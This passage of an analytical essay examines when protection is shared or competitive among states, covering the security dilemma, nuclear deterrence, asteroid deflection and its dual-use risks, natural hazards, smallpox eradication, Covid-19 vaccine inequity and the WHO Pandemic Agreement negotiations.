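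The years before 1914 appear twice because governments act on what they believe about weapons. With the same railways and machine guns but different beliefs about them, the European powers could have felt safe behind strong frontiers, and nobody would have had to mobilise in a hurry. Jervis even allows that ignorance can make states safer. American and Soviet bombers in the 1950s were so vulnerable on the ground that each side had good reason to strike first, and the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully realised this.

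No state can reliably defend its cities against a large nuclear attack, but it can deter one by being able to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, even after suffering the attack. Jervis thought that this has the same effect as a strong advantage for the defence. Both sides can have this ability at the same time, and neither needs to match every missile the other builds. It was also fairly cheap, since by his account the United States was spending less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

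Missiles on submarines come closest to protecting one state without making its rival less secure. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to worry about how many the other has. A submarine's missiles are little use against other submarines, because submarines are hard to find. If both sides keep their missiles at sea, each can therefore have as many as it likes without making the other's less likely to survive. Missile defences and weapons that hunt missile submarines are the threatening ones in this setting, because a state that no longer feared retaliation would be free to attack.

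Some positional competition remains even then. When safety depends on threats, each government wants the other to believe that it is willing to risk war. Jervis thinks both sides can often have a reputation for resolve, because each is most determined about its own vital interests and the other knows it. But if leaders on both sides believe that having more warheads gives a side the advantage in a dispute, the side with more will tend to stand firm and the side with fewer will tend to give way, even if each could destroy the other several times over.

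Seitz and Ji also point out, in *When competition becomes contagious*, that an arms race between two states can produce weapons that threaten a third state's nuclear arsenal. New conventional missiles and better missile defences let even countries without nuclear weapons affect the nuclear balance. A submarine fleet that is safe from its main adversary may also need protection from that adversary's allies.

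### Whether great powers can escape

In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) rejects Jervis's view that great powers can sometimes get out of the dilemma or cooperate in spite of it. Rosato is a structural realist, so he explains how states behave mainly by the lack of any authority above them, rather than by their leaders or forms of government. He argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He compares the logic of structural realism with that of the theory descended from Jervis, reviews the historical record from 1871 to 1990, and concludes that structural realism explains great-power behaviour better.

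Glaser had already made the best reply in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). The lack of a world government is constant, so it can't explain why the likelihood of war and the appeal of cooperation vary, but changes in Jervis's two variables might. Rosato's claim leaves room for this, since he allows that competition may be more or less intense, and that difference may greatly affect a state's chances of survival. In the example above, a fall in the chance of war from 10% to 4% makes both states much safer, even if they keep competing.

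The period Rosato reviewed also includes deliberate attempts to make both sides secure. Jervis describes the bargain the United States and Japan struck at the Washington Naval Conference of 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Under these terms, the Japanese fleet would be too weak to win far from home, and an American fleet would have to cross an ocean without protected bases. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

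The bargain did not last. In 1930 Japan asked for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 60%, and took the American refusal as a sign that the United States wanted to keep open the possibility of attack. By 1941 Japan was trying to seize Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and no ratio of cruisers could have satisfied both sides. Supporters of Jervis can cite the years when the bargain held, while Rosato's can cite how it ended and how few such treaties there have been, which Jervis admits.

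In *Fear Factor* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Glaser recalls how the United States and the Soviet Union fitted their missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. Both ostensibly wanted more security, but the deployments made American land-based missiles more vulnerable and worsened relations. Glaser thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed the new missiles. If he is right, this example too supports both Rosato's account of what great powers do and Glaser's view of what they should do.

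How states behave and how they ought to behave are separate questions. John Mearsheimer, another prominent realist and a critic of Glaser, notes that Glaser's theory addresses only the second. A long record of competition may show that governments rarely choose restraint, but it can't by itself show that restraint would have made them less safe, or that their circumstances forced them to compete.

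The pessimists have stronger arguments about what governments can know. Mearsheimer doesn't think the offence-defence balance is a useful concept, or that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. History gives some support to the first point. Europe's leaders badly misjudged the balance in 1914, and after the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 Jervis could not say whether the latest conventional weapons favoured attack or defence. A government that doesn't know whether attack or defence has the advantage will find it hard to act on the difference.

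A state can try to prove that it is peaceful by giving up weapons it would need for an attack. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, this often leaves the state more vulnerable if the other side turns out to be aggressive. A convincing gesture may therefore be too dangerous to make, since one that carries no risk proves little. Rosato argued in an article that great powers' intentions are inscrutable, and Glaser and three other scholars replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

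States sometimes seem confident about one another's intentions, but even a correct judgement can become outdated. In 2003 Glaser observed that Western Europe and Japan were not arming against the United States, although it was by far the strongest country in the world. He thought the Europeans held back because they did not believe the Americans wanted to conquer them, rather than because they had no hope of catching up, since a united Europe had the resources to do so. In the same essay he called the West's relations with Russia promising, but wrote that it was not hard to imagine renewed competition with a stronger Russia in twenty years. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nineteen years later.

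Rosato is probably right that great powers never escape the security dilemma entirely. Their governments can't bind their successors, and almost any serious army could be used against another state. But that doesn't make security zero-sum. The dilemma can always be present and still be much more dangerous in some decades than in others, and Jervis's and Glaser's arguments depend only on that variation.

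### When a rival wants more than safety

The argument so far assumes that both states would be content to be left alone. Some states want territory or influence for its own sake, and Glaser calls these states greedy. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state and reassure a frightened one. Glaser argues that many states are both, which makes them especially hard to deal with. Building a stronger army may deter such a state but also frighten it more, while restraint may reassure it but also tempt it to expand.

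He suggests that Russia may be such a state. On this reading, Russia had designs on Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting it, and the prospect of Ukrainian membership then made Russia feel insecure as well. NATO's slow approach of holding out membership without granting it may have been the worst of both worlds, since it could alarm Russia without protecting Ukraine. If this is right, the West probably never had a good option.

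Security between China and the United States is much more zero-sum around Taiwan than across the Pacific. Neither country could realistically invade the other's homeland, and both have nuclear forces that can survive an attack, so they have little reason to fear each other across the ocean. But China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory, while the United States rejects the use of force to settle the matter and is committed to being able to defend the island. Even weapons useful only for repelling an invasion would look threatening to China, because they would weaken its ability to coerce Taiwan and might encourage Taiwan to declare independence.

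Glaser calls this a dispute about the status quo rather than strictly a security dilemma. Jervis's second variable, whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, helps little here, since China would object to the defences even if it were certain that they were defences. Control of Taiwan resembles Hirsch's last plot on the beach, because China can't have it unless the present government in Taipei loses it. The conflict over the island may therefore be win-lose, though a nuclear war over it would be a disaster for everyone involved.

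### The disasters that enemies share

Every government in a nuclear rivalry has an interest in avoiding a war that is unintended or that no side could win. Protection against such wars is therefore shared, even between states that agree on nothing else.

The most far-reaching reason is nuclear winter. In 1983, scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could rise above the rain that would otherwise wash it out and block sunlight, perhaps for years. Temperatures would drop and harvests would fail far from any explosion. Researchers still disagree about how much of a modern city would burn and how much soot would rise that high, so the effect might range from a few bad harvests to a worldwide famine.

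A severe nuclear winter would be what economists call a public bad. Countries that had stayed out of the war would go hungry along with those that had fought it. The attacker's people could starve even if its first strike had destroyed every enemy missile and its chance of winning in the contest formula was close to 1. The famine wouldn't necessarily cause human extinction, but it would be one of the worst consequences of the attack, and military superiority couldn't protect the attacker from it.

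Avoiding an accidental war is largely a weakest-link good, because one careless government is enough to start one. A careful state therefore has a selfish reason to make its enemy more careful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) recounts how the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

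The design was a nonrival good, so the Americans had no fewer locks after they had explained it. Their own locks were also worth no less to them if the Soviets had some too. If anything, the Americans were better off, since a Soviet officer acting alone could have killed a great many of them. Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why the sharing was possible. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. If a government can't explain a safety device without explaining the weapon as well, it may keep the device to itself even though it would prefer the enemy to have one.

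Other arrangements reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, using sensors that met an agreed standard. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI systems, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement required the parties to trust each other's aims, although an aircraft's cameras are much easier to inspect than a nuclear command system.

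A state can become safer when its enemy's weapons are better protected. Around 1960, Jervis recalls, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. A Soviet leader whose missiles could survive an attack would not have to launch them at the first radar warning. But a less vulnerable enemy is harder to coerce, and may feel freer to do other things the first state dislikes. A government that values its power to threaten may therefore reject a measure that would make both countries safer.

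The shared fear of war can become a bargaining tool, because a state that seems less afraid can demand more for its cooperation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were contesting something that only one could win, but each was also trying not to frighten the other into firing first. When Nikita Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy that he was willing to withdraw the Soviet missiles, he added that his government knew it could not successfully attack the United States. He admitted this weakness to assure Kennedy that the United States did not need to strike first.

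## Protection against asteroids and other natural hazards

Protection against asteroids is closer to purely shared than any other kind of protection. When astronomers publish an asteroid's orbit, every government can use the data without leaving less for the others. Deflection is a best-shot good, meaning that the outcome depends on the single most effective effort, so one capable state can protect everyone, including its enemies.

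Protection against an asteroid is excludable in practice only if the asteroid is too small to threaten civilisation. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) puts the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of about 1.5 kilometres. An impact of that size would probably kill more than a billion people, mostly by ending agriculture, so no state could safely let such an asteroid fall on a rival. An asteroid 60 metres wide might destroy a city. If it were heading for a poor country with no space programme, the space powers could decline to launch a mission, or ask for something in return.

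### What DART showed

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a 580-kilogram spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither was a danger to Earth. According to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025), the mission had to change the 12-hour orbital period by at least 73 seconds. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, measured a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. The change would have been about 7 minutes if Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, but the crash also threw out a lot of debris, and the recoil added to the push.

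The European spacecraft Hera has since reached Didymos and Dimorphos. Its pictures show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos (Astronomy Now, *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals*, 2026). Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the two asteroids.

A small push is enough if it comes early. Pushing an asteroid forwards or backwards along its path changes how long it takes to go round the Sun, so it gets further ahead of or behind schedule on every lap. If its speed changes by Δv at a time *t* before the predicted impact, it will be off schedule by a distance of roughly

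d ≈ 3 × Δv × t

An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to shift by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, to miss. With ten years' notice, its speed has to change by about 7 millimetres per second, and with one year's notice by about 7 centimetres per second. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same blow to a lone asteroid of that size would have to come about 25 years before the asteroid was due to hit the Earth.

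A 1.5-kilometre asteroid has nearly a thousand times the volume of Dimorphos, so an impact like DART's would change its speed only about a thousandth as much. DART successfully tested a way to protect a city or a region. Saving civilisation from a larger asteroid would take many such impactors, a very long warning, or nuclear explosives.

Only the United States has tried this so far, but in 2025 Chinese space officials described plans for a similar test, in which one spacecraft would strike a small asteroid while another observed. Having a second country capable of deflecting asteroids is useful even though only one mission has to work. If each of two independent missions had an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 96%.

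### The warning about 2024 YR4

The first real test of the international warning system began on 27 December 2024, when a telescope in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies set up on the UN's recommendation, runs the system. It issues a warning if an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to require a warning.

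IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) estimated that the asteroid had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth and was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The warning went to the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs all member states, and to a group of space agencies that plans possible missions.

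NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Five days later, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), it was 0.004%. A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal. Astronomers start with a long line of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth covers a small part of it. New observations shorten the line, so the Earth covers a larger share and the chance rises, until the line no longer touches the Earth and the chance falls to almost zero.

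For another year, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had an estimated 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Then the James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026, and NASA (2026) now expects it to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts the asteroid's width at about 61 metres and rules out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

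The possible impact points ran across the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. None were in the United States or mainland Europe, but American and European agencies still calculated the odds of an impact and published them, at almost no cost to themselves. Because the danger went away, nobody found out whether they would also have paid for a mission to protect cities in other countries.

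### Could the protection become a weapon?

Sagan, the astronomer who had also warned of nuclear winter, and Ostro, who studied asteroids at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, supported a search for dangerous asteroids. A proposed survey would have found over 95% of those at least a kilometre wide within 30 years, for about $300 million. But they opposed developing the means to deflect asteroids before anyone had found one that needed deflecting. Their argument has four premises:

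1. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. This is harder, but not by orders of magnitude.
2. An attacker would be able to find a suitable asteroid. Of the hundred or so large ones then known, only about one a century would pass close enough. A full survey would reveal about 2,000, and the wait might then be only a few years.
3. Somebody might want to do it. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of things that the German people would need to survive.
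4. Waiting costs little. An impact that threatens civilisation happens only about once in 500,000 years, and a survey would probably give decades of warning.

Their example of a suitable asteroid was 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer into the Earth in 2070.

The argument works even if misuse is very unlikely. A perfect defence could remove no more than the natural risk, which is 1 in 500,000 per year on Sagan and Ostro's figures. If having the defence creates a higher yearly chance that somebody will cause an equally bad impact, the world is better off without it. Sagan and Ostro also expected any nation that acquired the technology to alarm the others, which would create a security dilemma in the one area that seemed free of it. They thought it "wildly unrealistic" to rely on the UN to control the technology, or on several countries to keep one another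 in check.

Founders Pledge's *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* gives the fullest reply (an SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet). Its best point is that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is harder than deflecting one away. A defender can use almost any path that misses the Earth, while an attacker has to hit it, and probably a particular part of it. Other countries could also see the asteroid coming and push it off course again. According to NASA, its DART mission could not have put Didymos on a path to the Earth.

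Asteroids would also make poor weapons for a government with a political aim. An attack would take months at best from decision to impact, compared with about half an hour for a nuclear missile, and the dispute might be over by then. Founders Pledge quotes a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find asteroids that would do as much damage as nuclear weapons, so only the large ones are rare. But the study concluded that countries with nuclear arsenals might find asteroid weapons "of only academic interest".

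These replies are more convincing about governments than about the madmen Sagan and Ostro had in mind, who might not care about the delay or which country they hit. Founders Pledge answers that someone who wants to kill nearly everybody would find a biological weapon much cheaper than a space programme. That is probably true of a cult, but it is less reassuring about a dictator who inherits a deflection system that a previous government paid for. Ord thinks a self-inflicted impact is extremely unlikely, but accepts that it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

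Two facts weaken the premise that developing a defence can wait. DART moved its target much further than a simple collision would have, and engineers would want to learn about such effects before they had to deflect a dangerous asteroid. Some comets also arrive from beyond the outermost planet with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro knew this, but thought that a defence against such comets was unaffordable and would be even more dangerous.

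Space agencies have so far avoided most of the risk that asteroid defenses will be misused. They search for asteroids, and NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find more. NASA's DART mission tested a deflection method that can barely move a small asteroid, and no agency keeps a fleet of nuclear-armed rockets ready for a large one. Such a fleet would raise much more concern about misuse than another mission like DART.

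### Moving the point of impact

Deflection can also endanger people even when everyone involved means well. Pushing an asteroid along its path changes when it arrives. Because the Earth is turning and moving, this shifts the predicted point of impact across the surface and, if the push is strong enough, off the planet. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits the Earth, but at a different point along that track.

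Suppose an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4, on the same line of possible impact points, is certain to hit a city in West Africa and kill a million people. Pushing it one way would move the impact towards South America, and pushing it the other way would move it towards South Asia. A mission has a 90% chance of making it miss, and otherwise it will hit a city of two million in South Asia. The expected number of deaths drops from 1,000,000 to 200,000, which is an excellent result overall. But the mission is not shared protection for the people of the second city, who were in no danger before and now have a 10% chance of being killed.

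*From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021), a study of the legal problems, calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma". It adds that a state able to divert an asteroid only part of the way could choose which region to sacrifice, and might spare an industrial area rather than a crowded one, or the reverse. Operators using a slow method, such as a spacecraft that pushes an asteroid gently for years, might have to start before anyone knew where the asteroid would hit. *Threat Mitigation*, a proposal for such a spacecraft, therefore argues that the public would need great confidence in both the method and the agency that used it.

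Even a scientific mission could accidentally put an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. The asteroid Apophis will pass about 38,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre in 2029. Near its path are "keyholes", small regions of space where the Earth's gravity would bend the asteroid's orbit towards a later collision. A spacecraft that hit Apophis by accident might knock it into one. Because of this risk, Boley and Byers (2021) argue in *Precautionary Planetary Defence* for some restraint before the flyby and close coordination among the countries that want to visit.

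No international body can order a deflection or forbid one. IAWN and its partner group can only inform and advise, so the decision would fall to whichever state could launch the mission. Countries would have the most reason to disagree about small asteroids, which don't threaten humanity as a whole. An asteroid large enough to darken the sky everywhere would endanger every country wherever it hit, so moving the point of impact from one continent to another would make hardly anyone less safe.

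### Nuclear explosives

Large asteroids raise a different problem, because the most practical way to move one at short notice is probably with nuclear weapons. Since a single hard push might break the asteroid apart, Sagan and Ostro described setting off several bombs above its surface, each of up to 20 megatons, and checking its path after every explosion.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits all nuclear explosions in space, including peaceful ones, so it prohibits exploding a nuclear bomb at an asteroid. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits stationing nuclear weapons in space, though this might not apply to a bomb on its way to an asteroid. Amending the 1963 treaty requires the consent of the United States, Britain and Russia. China never signed that treaty and is not bound by it.

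Sagan and Ostro presumed that governments would relax the rules to save civilisation, and a court probably wouldn't stop them. Preparation is more difficult, because nobody could fully test the system without exploding bombs in space while no asteroid was coming, and other countries might reasonably take that for a weapons test. An exception for asteroids would also give governments an excuse to keep very large warheads. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the country was keeping parts of some old warheads while officials considered using them against asteroids. Sagan and Ostro had noticed twenty years earlier that the idea appealed to parts of the defence establishment whose budgets were shrinking.

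### Volcanoes and failed harvests

Asteroids are a small part of natural risk. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet and about 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano. The supervolcano risk accounts for nearly all of his estimate for natural hazards. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting. An eruption would put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, forming a haze that would dim sunlight for years. The much smaller eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 ruined harvests as far away as Europe and North America the following summer.

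Since people can't remove the danger, they have to survive it, and the means of survival are much less of a shared good than asteroid deflection. A million tonnes of grain will feed five million people for a year at 200 kilograms each, but it will last only six months if another five million people share it. Grain is also a private good, so its owner can refuse to share it. Even in the much milder shortage of 2008, several rice-growing countries restricted exports to protect their own consumers, which helped push the world price far higher and hurt countries that depended on imports.

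A government that builds its grain reserve in years of plenty takes little from anyone, and it will have less need to outbid poorer countries after a volcanic eruption. Any grain it buys once the eruption has darkened the sky comes out of someone else's supply.

A shelter with a few years of food protects only the people it admits. Like the imaginary island that closed its ports against a pandemic, it may save the species without helping anyone outside, though it does them no harm unless it has taken supplies they needed. (Shelters against nuclear attack are another matter, because an enemy may see them as preparation for a war.)

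Knowledge is the most shareable protection against lost sunlight. Researchers have studied how to grow seaweed, turn wood into edible sugar and move hardy crops closer to the equator after a disaster that blocks the sun. If one country works out these methods, every other country can copy them without leaving the first with less food. Some countries may not be able to carry them out, however, because the methods require factories and farmland, which, like grain, are not shared.

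### How much of existential security this is

Humanity's long survival rules out a natural extinction risk as high as 1% per century. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall use it to calculate a more exact limit. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long, which suggests a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. This is close to Ord's own estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century.

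The record might be misleadingly good, because nobody would be around to do the calculation if humans had died out. The researchers tested for this bias and concluded that it was unlikely to affect the limits much. Their result also agrees with how long other mammal species tend to last.

The calculation covers only extinction. Foragers survived an ice age, but that is little evidence that a civilisation dependent on a few staple crops could recover from several lost harvests. People have farmed for only about 10,000 years, so the same method can't rule out a risk as high as about 2% per century of a disaster that ends farming for good. The real risk is probably much lower, but the record is too short to show this.

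By Ord's estimates, removing every natural risk would lower total existential risk over the next century from about 16.67% to 16.66%. Asteroids would account for about a hundredth of that reduction. The most purely shared protection is therefore a very small part of what existential security now requires, but searching for asteroids is cheap enough to be worth doing anyway.

Protection against natural hazards would matter more if people eliminated the dangers they create themselves. A natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would still end humanity after about a million years on average. Existential security in Ord's sense has to last, so somebody will eventually have to learn to move large asteroids. Sagan and Ostro accepted this and thought the need would probably arise within the next few hundred thousand years.

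## Protection against pandemics

Protection against pandemics includes almost every kind of good. Everyone benefits if a disease is eradicated. Outbreak warnings and genetic sequences are nonrival, but whoever has them can withhold them. Vaccine doses are scarce at first, so countries compete for them. Masks and clean indoor air protect both the people who use them and the people nearby. As long as the disease is natural, none of these protections gives one country a reason to fear another. But if states suspect each other of preparing to spread disease on purpose, even vaccine research can look threatening.

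### The eradication of smallpox

Eradication is a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can spread back to the rest. Smallpox, which killed about 2 million people a year in the late 1950s, is the only human disease ever eradicated. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a history from a Washington think tank, counts six other attempts, none of which has succeeded.

The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958, at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. It had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers from India and Pakistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. It also wanted to challenge American influence at the WHO. The United States was busy with a failing campaign against malaria and did little about smallpox until 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson declared that no country was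 safe from the disease while it existed anywhere. Johnson's officials also hoped to win over poor countries that might otherwise turn to communism.

The United States spent $32 million and sent more than 100 technical staff to help eradicate smallpox, while the Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

The Cold War probably helped the campaign to eradicate smallpox. Prestige is a positional good, but the superpowers competed for it by giving aid. Their doctors also got on better than their governments did. When some of the Soviet vaccine turned out not to work, the campaign's American director, Donald Henderson, settled the matter quietly with his Soviet colleagues.

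Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the cost of the main campaign, from 1967 to 1979, at about $300 million. Countries that still had the disease paid two-thirds of this. Smallpox had been costing developing countries at least $1 billion a year, and rich countries were spending about $350 million a year on vaccination to keep it out. Vaccination cost the United States about $150 million in 1968, or 75 cents per person, and nine people died of complications from the vaccine. At that rate, the country recovered its $32 million contribution to the campaign within about eleven weeks of ending vaccination. CSIS gives a much lower estimate of American vaccination spending, $15–20 million a year, but even at that rate the country recovered its contribution in about two years.

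In the early 1960s the WHO spent only about $0.5 million a year on smallpox, and until 1966 it had five full-time employees in the field, even though returns like these should have made money easy to find. By the higher estimate, the United States could have paid for the entire campaign out of two years' savings.

Part of the explanation is that some of the weakest links could not do their share. The theory of weakest-link goods predicts little free riding, but even a willing country may be too poor or at war. Bangladesh had been free of smallpox until refugees from its war of independence brought the disease back, and refugees from Ethiopia later did the same in Somalia. Other countries then had to help, and each could hope that another would pay. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* models this problem and shows that coordination is not always enough to eradicate a disease, even when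 the benefits to the world exceed the costs.

Eradication is also rarely possible. The disease must be easy to recognise, and it must live only in humans, because otherwise it can return from animals. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988, has cut cases by 99.9% at a cost of more than $18 billion, but it has missed its original deadline by over 25 years. Countries need other kinds of protection against a new disease that spreads around the world in a few months.

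### Warnings and genetic sequences

The first country to notice a new disease can warn all the others at almost no expense, but the warning may harm the country that gives it. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Such restrictions may make other countries more reluctant to report what they find.

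A pathogen's genetic sequence is even easier to share. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and companies on other continents began designing vaccines within days, before they had a sample.

Governments can still withhold samples and sequences, and may do so to get something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians were unlikely to receive. Four years later, the WHO's members agreed on a system for flu in which laboratories share samples and manufacturers promise the WHO some of their vaccine. No such system existed for other diseases when Covid-19 arrived.

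### Who got the Covid-19 vaccines

Countries competed hard for vaccines in the first year because there were not enough for everyone. *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* provides the table's figures for the early months, and *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* provides those for the end of 2021.

| | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
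|---|---|---|
| Share of the first 700 million doses, to about April 2021 | 87% (high- and upper-middle-income) | 0.2% (low-income) |
| People vaccinated by then | 1 in 4 | fewer than 1 in 500 |
| People fully vaccinated by the end of 2021 | about 75% (high-income) | under 2% in many low-income countries |

An international scheme called COVAX was supposed to prevent this. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters* it had shipped only 311 million by October. By then, some rich countries were already considering third doses for their own people.

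The study of vaccine sharing estimates that distributing the same doses worldwide in proportion to need would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, but led to more infections in the most highly vaccinated countries. The competition for doses was therefore win-lose, but far from zero-sum, since poorer countries would have gained much more from sharing than richer ones lost. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* finds that more than half of the deaths in twenty poorer countries could have been avoided if they had vaccinated people as fast as rich countries did. In the model, receiving the same number of doses earlier would have reduced deaths by 6% to 50%. These estimates come from simulated epidemics and vary widely, but doses clearly did more good in places that had hardly any.

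A government that hoards vaccine loses some of the benefit, because every infection it fails to prevent abroad gives the virus another chance to spread or change. This danger was not enough to make governments share, because a minister who gave away doses while voters were still waiting would have taken an obvious political risk for a benefit that was hard to see.

By 2022 there was more COVID-19 vaccine than people wanted, and the competition for doses largely ended. A faster or deadlier pandemic might do most of its damage before supply meets demand. Spare vaccine factories would help supply catch up sooner, and a country can build them before a pandemic without taking anything from anyone else.

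### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under it, countries that find a dangerous pathogen are to share samples and sequences quickly. In return, participating manufacturers are to give the WHO access to a share of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make against it. The target in a pandemic emergency is 20% of output, with at least half donated and the rest offered at affordable prices. For the first 700 million doses of Covid vaccine, 20% would have been 140 million, whereas COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing scheme, had delivered about 38 million by the end of March 2021.

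The agreement leaves the details to an annex, and countries cannot sign it until the WHO's assembly has adopted that annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, home to several of the biggest vaccine makers, left the negotiations in January 2025, when it announced that it would withdraw from the WHO.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two main proposals for the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). African countries want the countries that supply pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would instead connect existing laboratories and databases, with several levels of access. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would tie access to benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised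 countries replied that such contracts could slow research and drive scientists to get their data elsewhere.

South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from a think tank of developing countries, argues that the annex must not allow any other route to the pathogens, open or restricted. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a company that can get a sequence for free has little reason to promise anything in return.

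A pathogen's genetic sequence is very hard to withhold for long, because anyone can copy it and, by the time a disease has become a pandemic, every affected country has samples. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, therefore thinks that control over pathogens gives poorer countries little reliable leverage, and that restrictions would hinder scientists trying to develop a vaccine. He would attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of the finished products, where governments have more power over manufacturers.

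Love's proposal would be easier to enforce, but mostly for governments that companies cannot risk offending. A poor country that refuses to authorise a vaccine mainly hurts its own people. The proposal would therefore depend on large, rich countries requiring manufacturers to send doses abroad while their own citizens were still waiting, which they failed to do in 2021.

The exchange of samples for vaccines is still only a plan. Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the assembly gave them another year. In September, developing countries again pressed for binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that "ideological polarisation" might derail the whole agreement. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes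 the September talks as mostly calm, with some convergence but no consensus. After another round in November, members repeated that they meant to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

### Clean air and masks

Masks and clean indoor air protect other people without any agreement between governments. Suppose a mask halves both the wearer's chance of catching a disease from a given contact and an infected wearer's chance of passing it on. If an infected person and an uninfected person share a room and either one wears a mask, the risk of infection falls by half. If both do, it falls by three-quarters.

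The benefit also reaches people who never wear a mask. On these assumptions, a mask wearer contributes only a quarter as much to an epidemic as anyone else. If each infected person would normally infect R₀ others, and a share *c* of the population wears masks, the average number falls to

R = R₀ × (1 − c + c/4)

With R₀ = 2 and 80% of people wearing masks, R is 0.8, so each group of cases produces a smaller one and the outbreak dies out. The real effect would be smaller if masks fitted badly or people took them off at home, where many infections happen.

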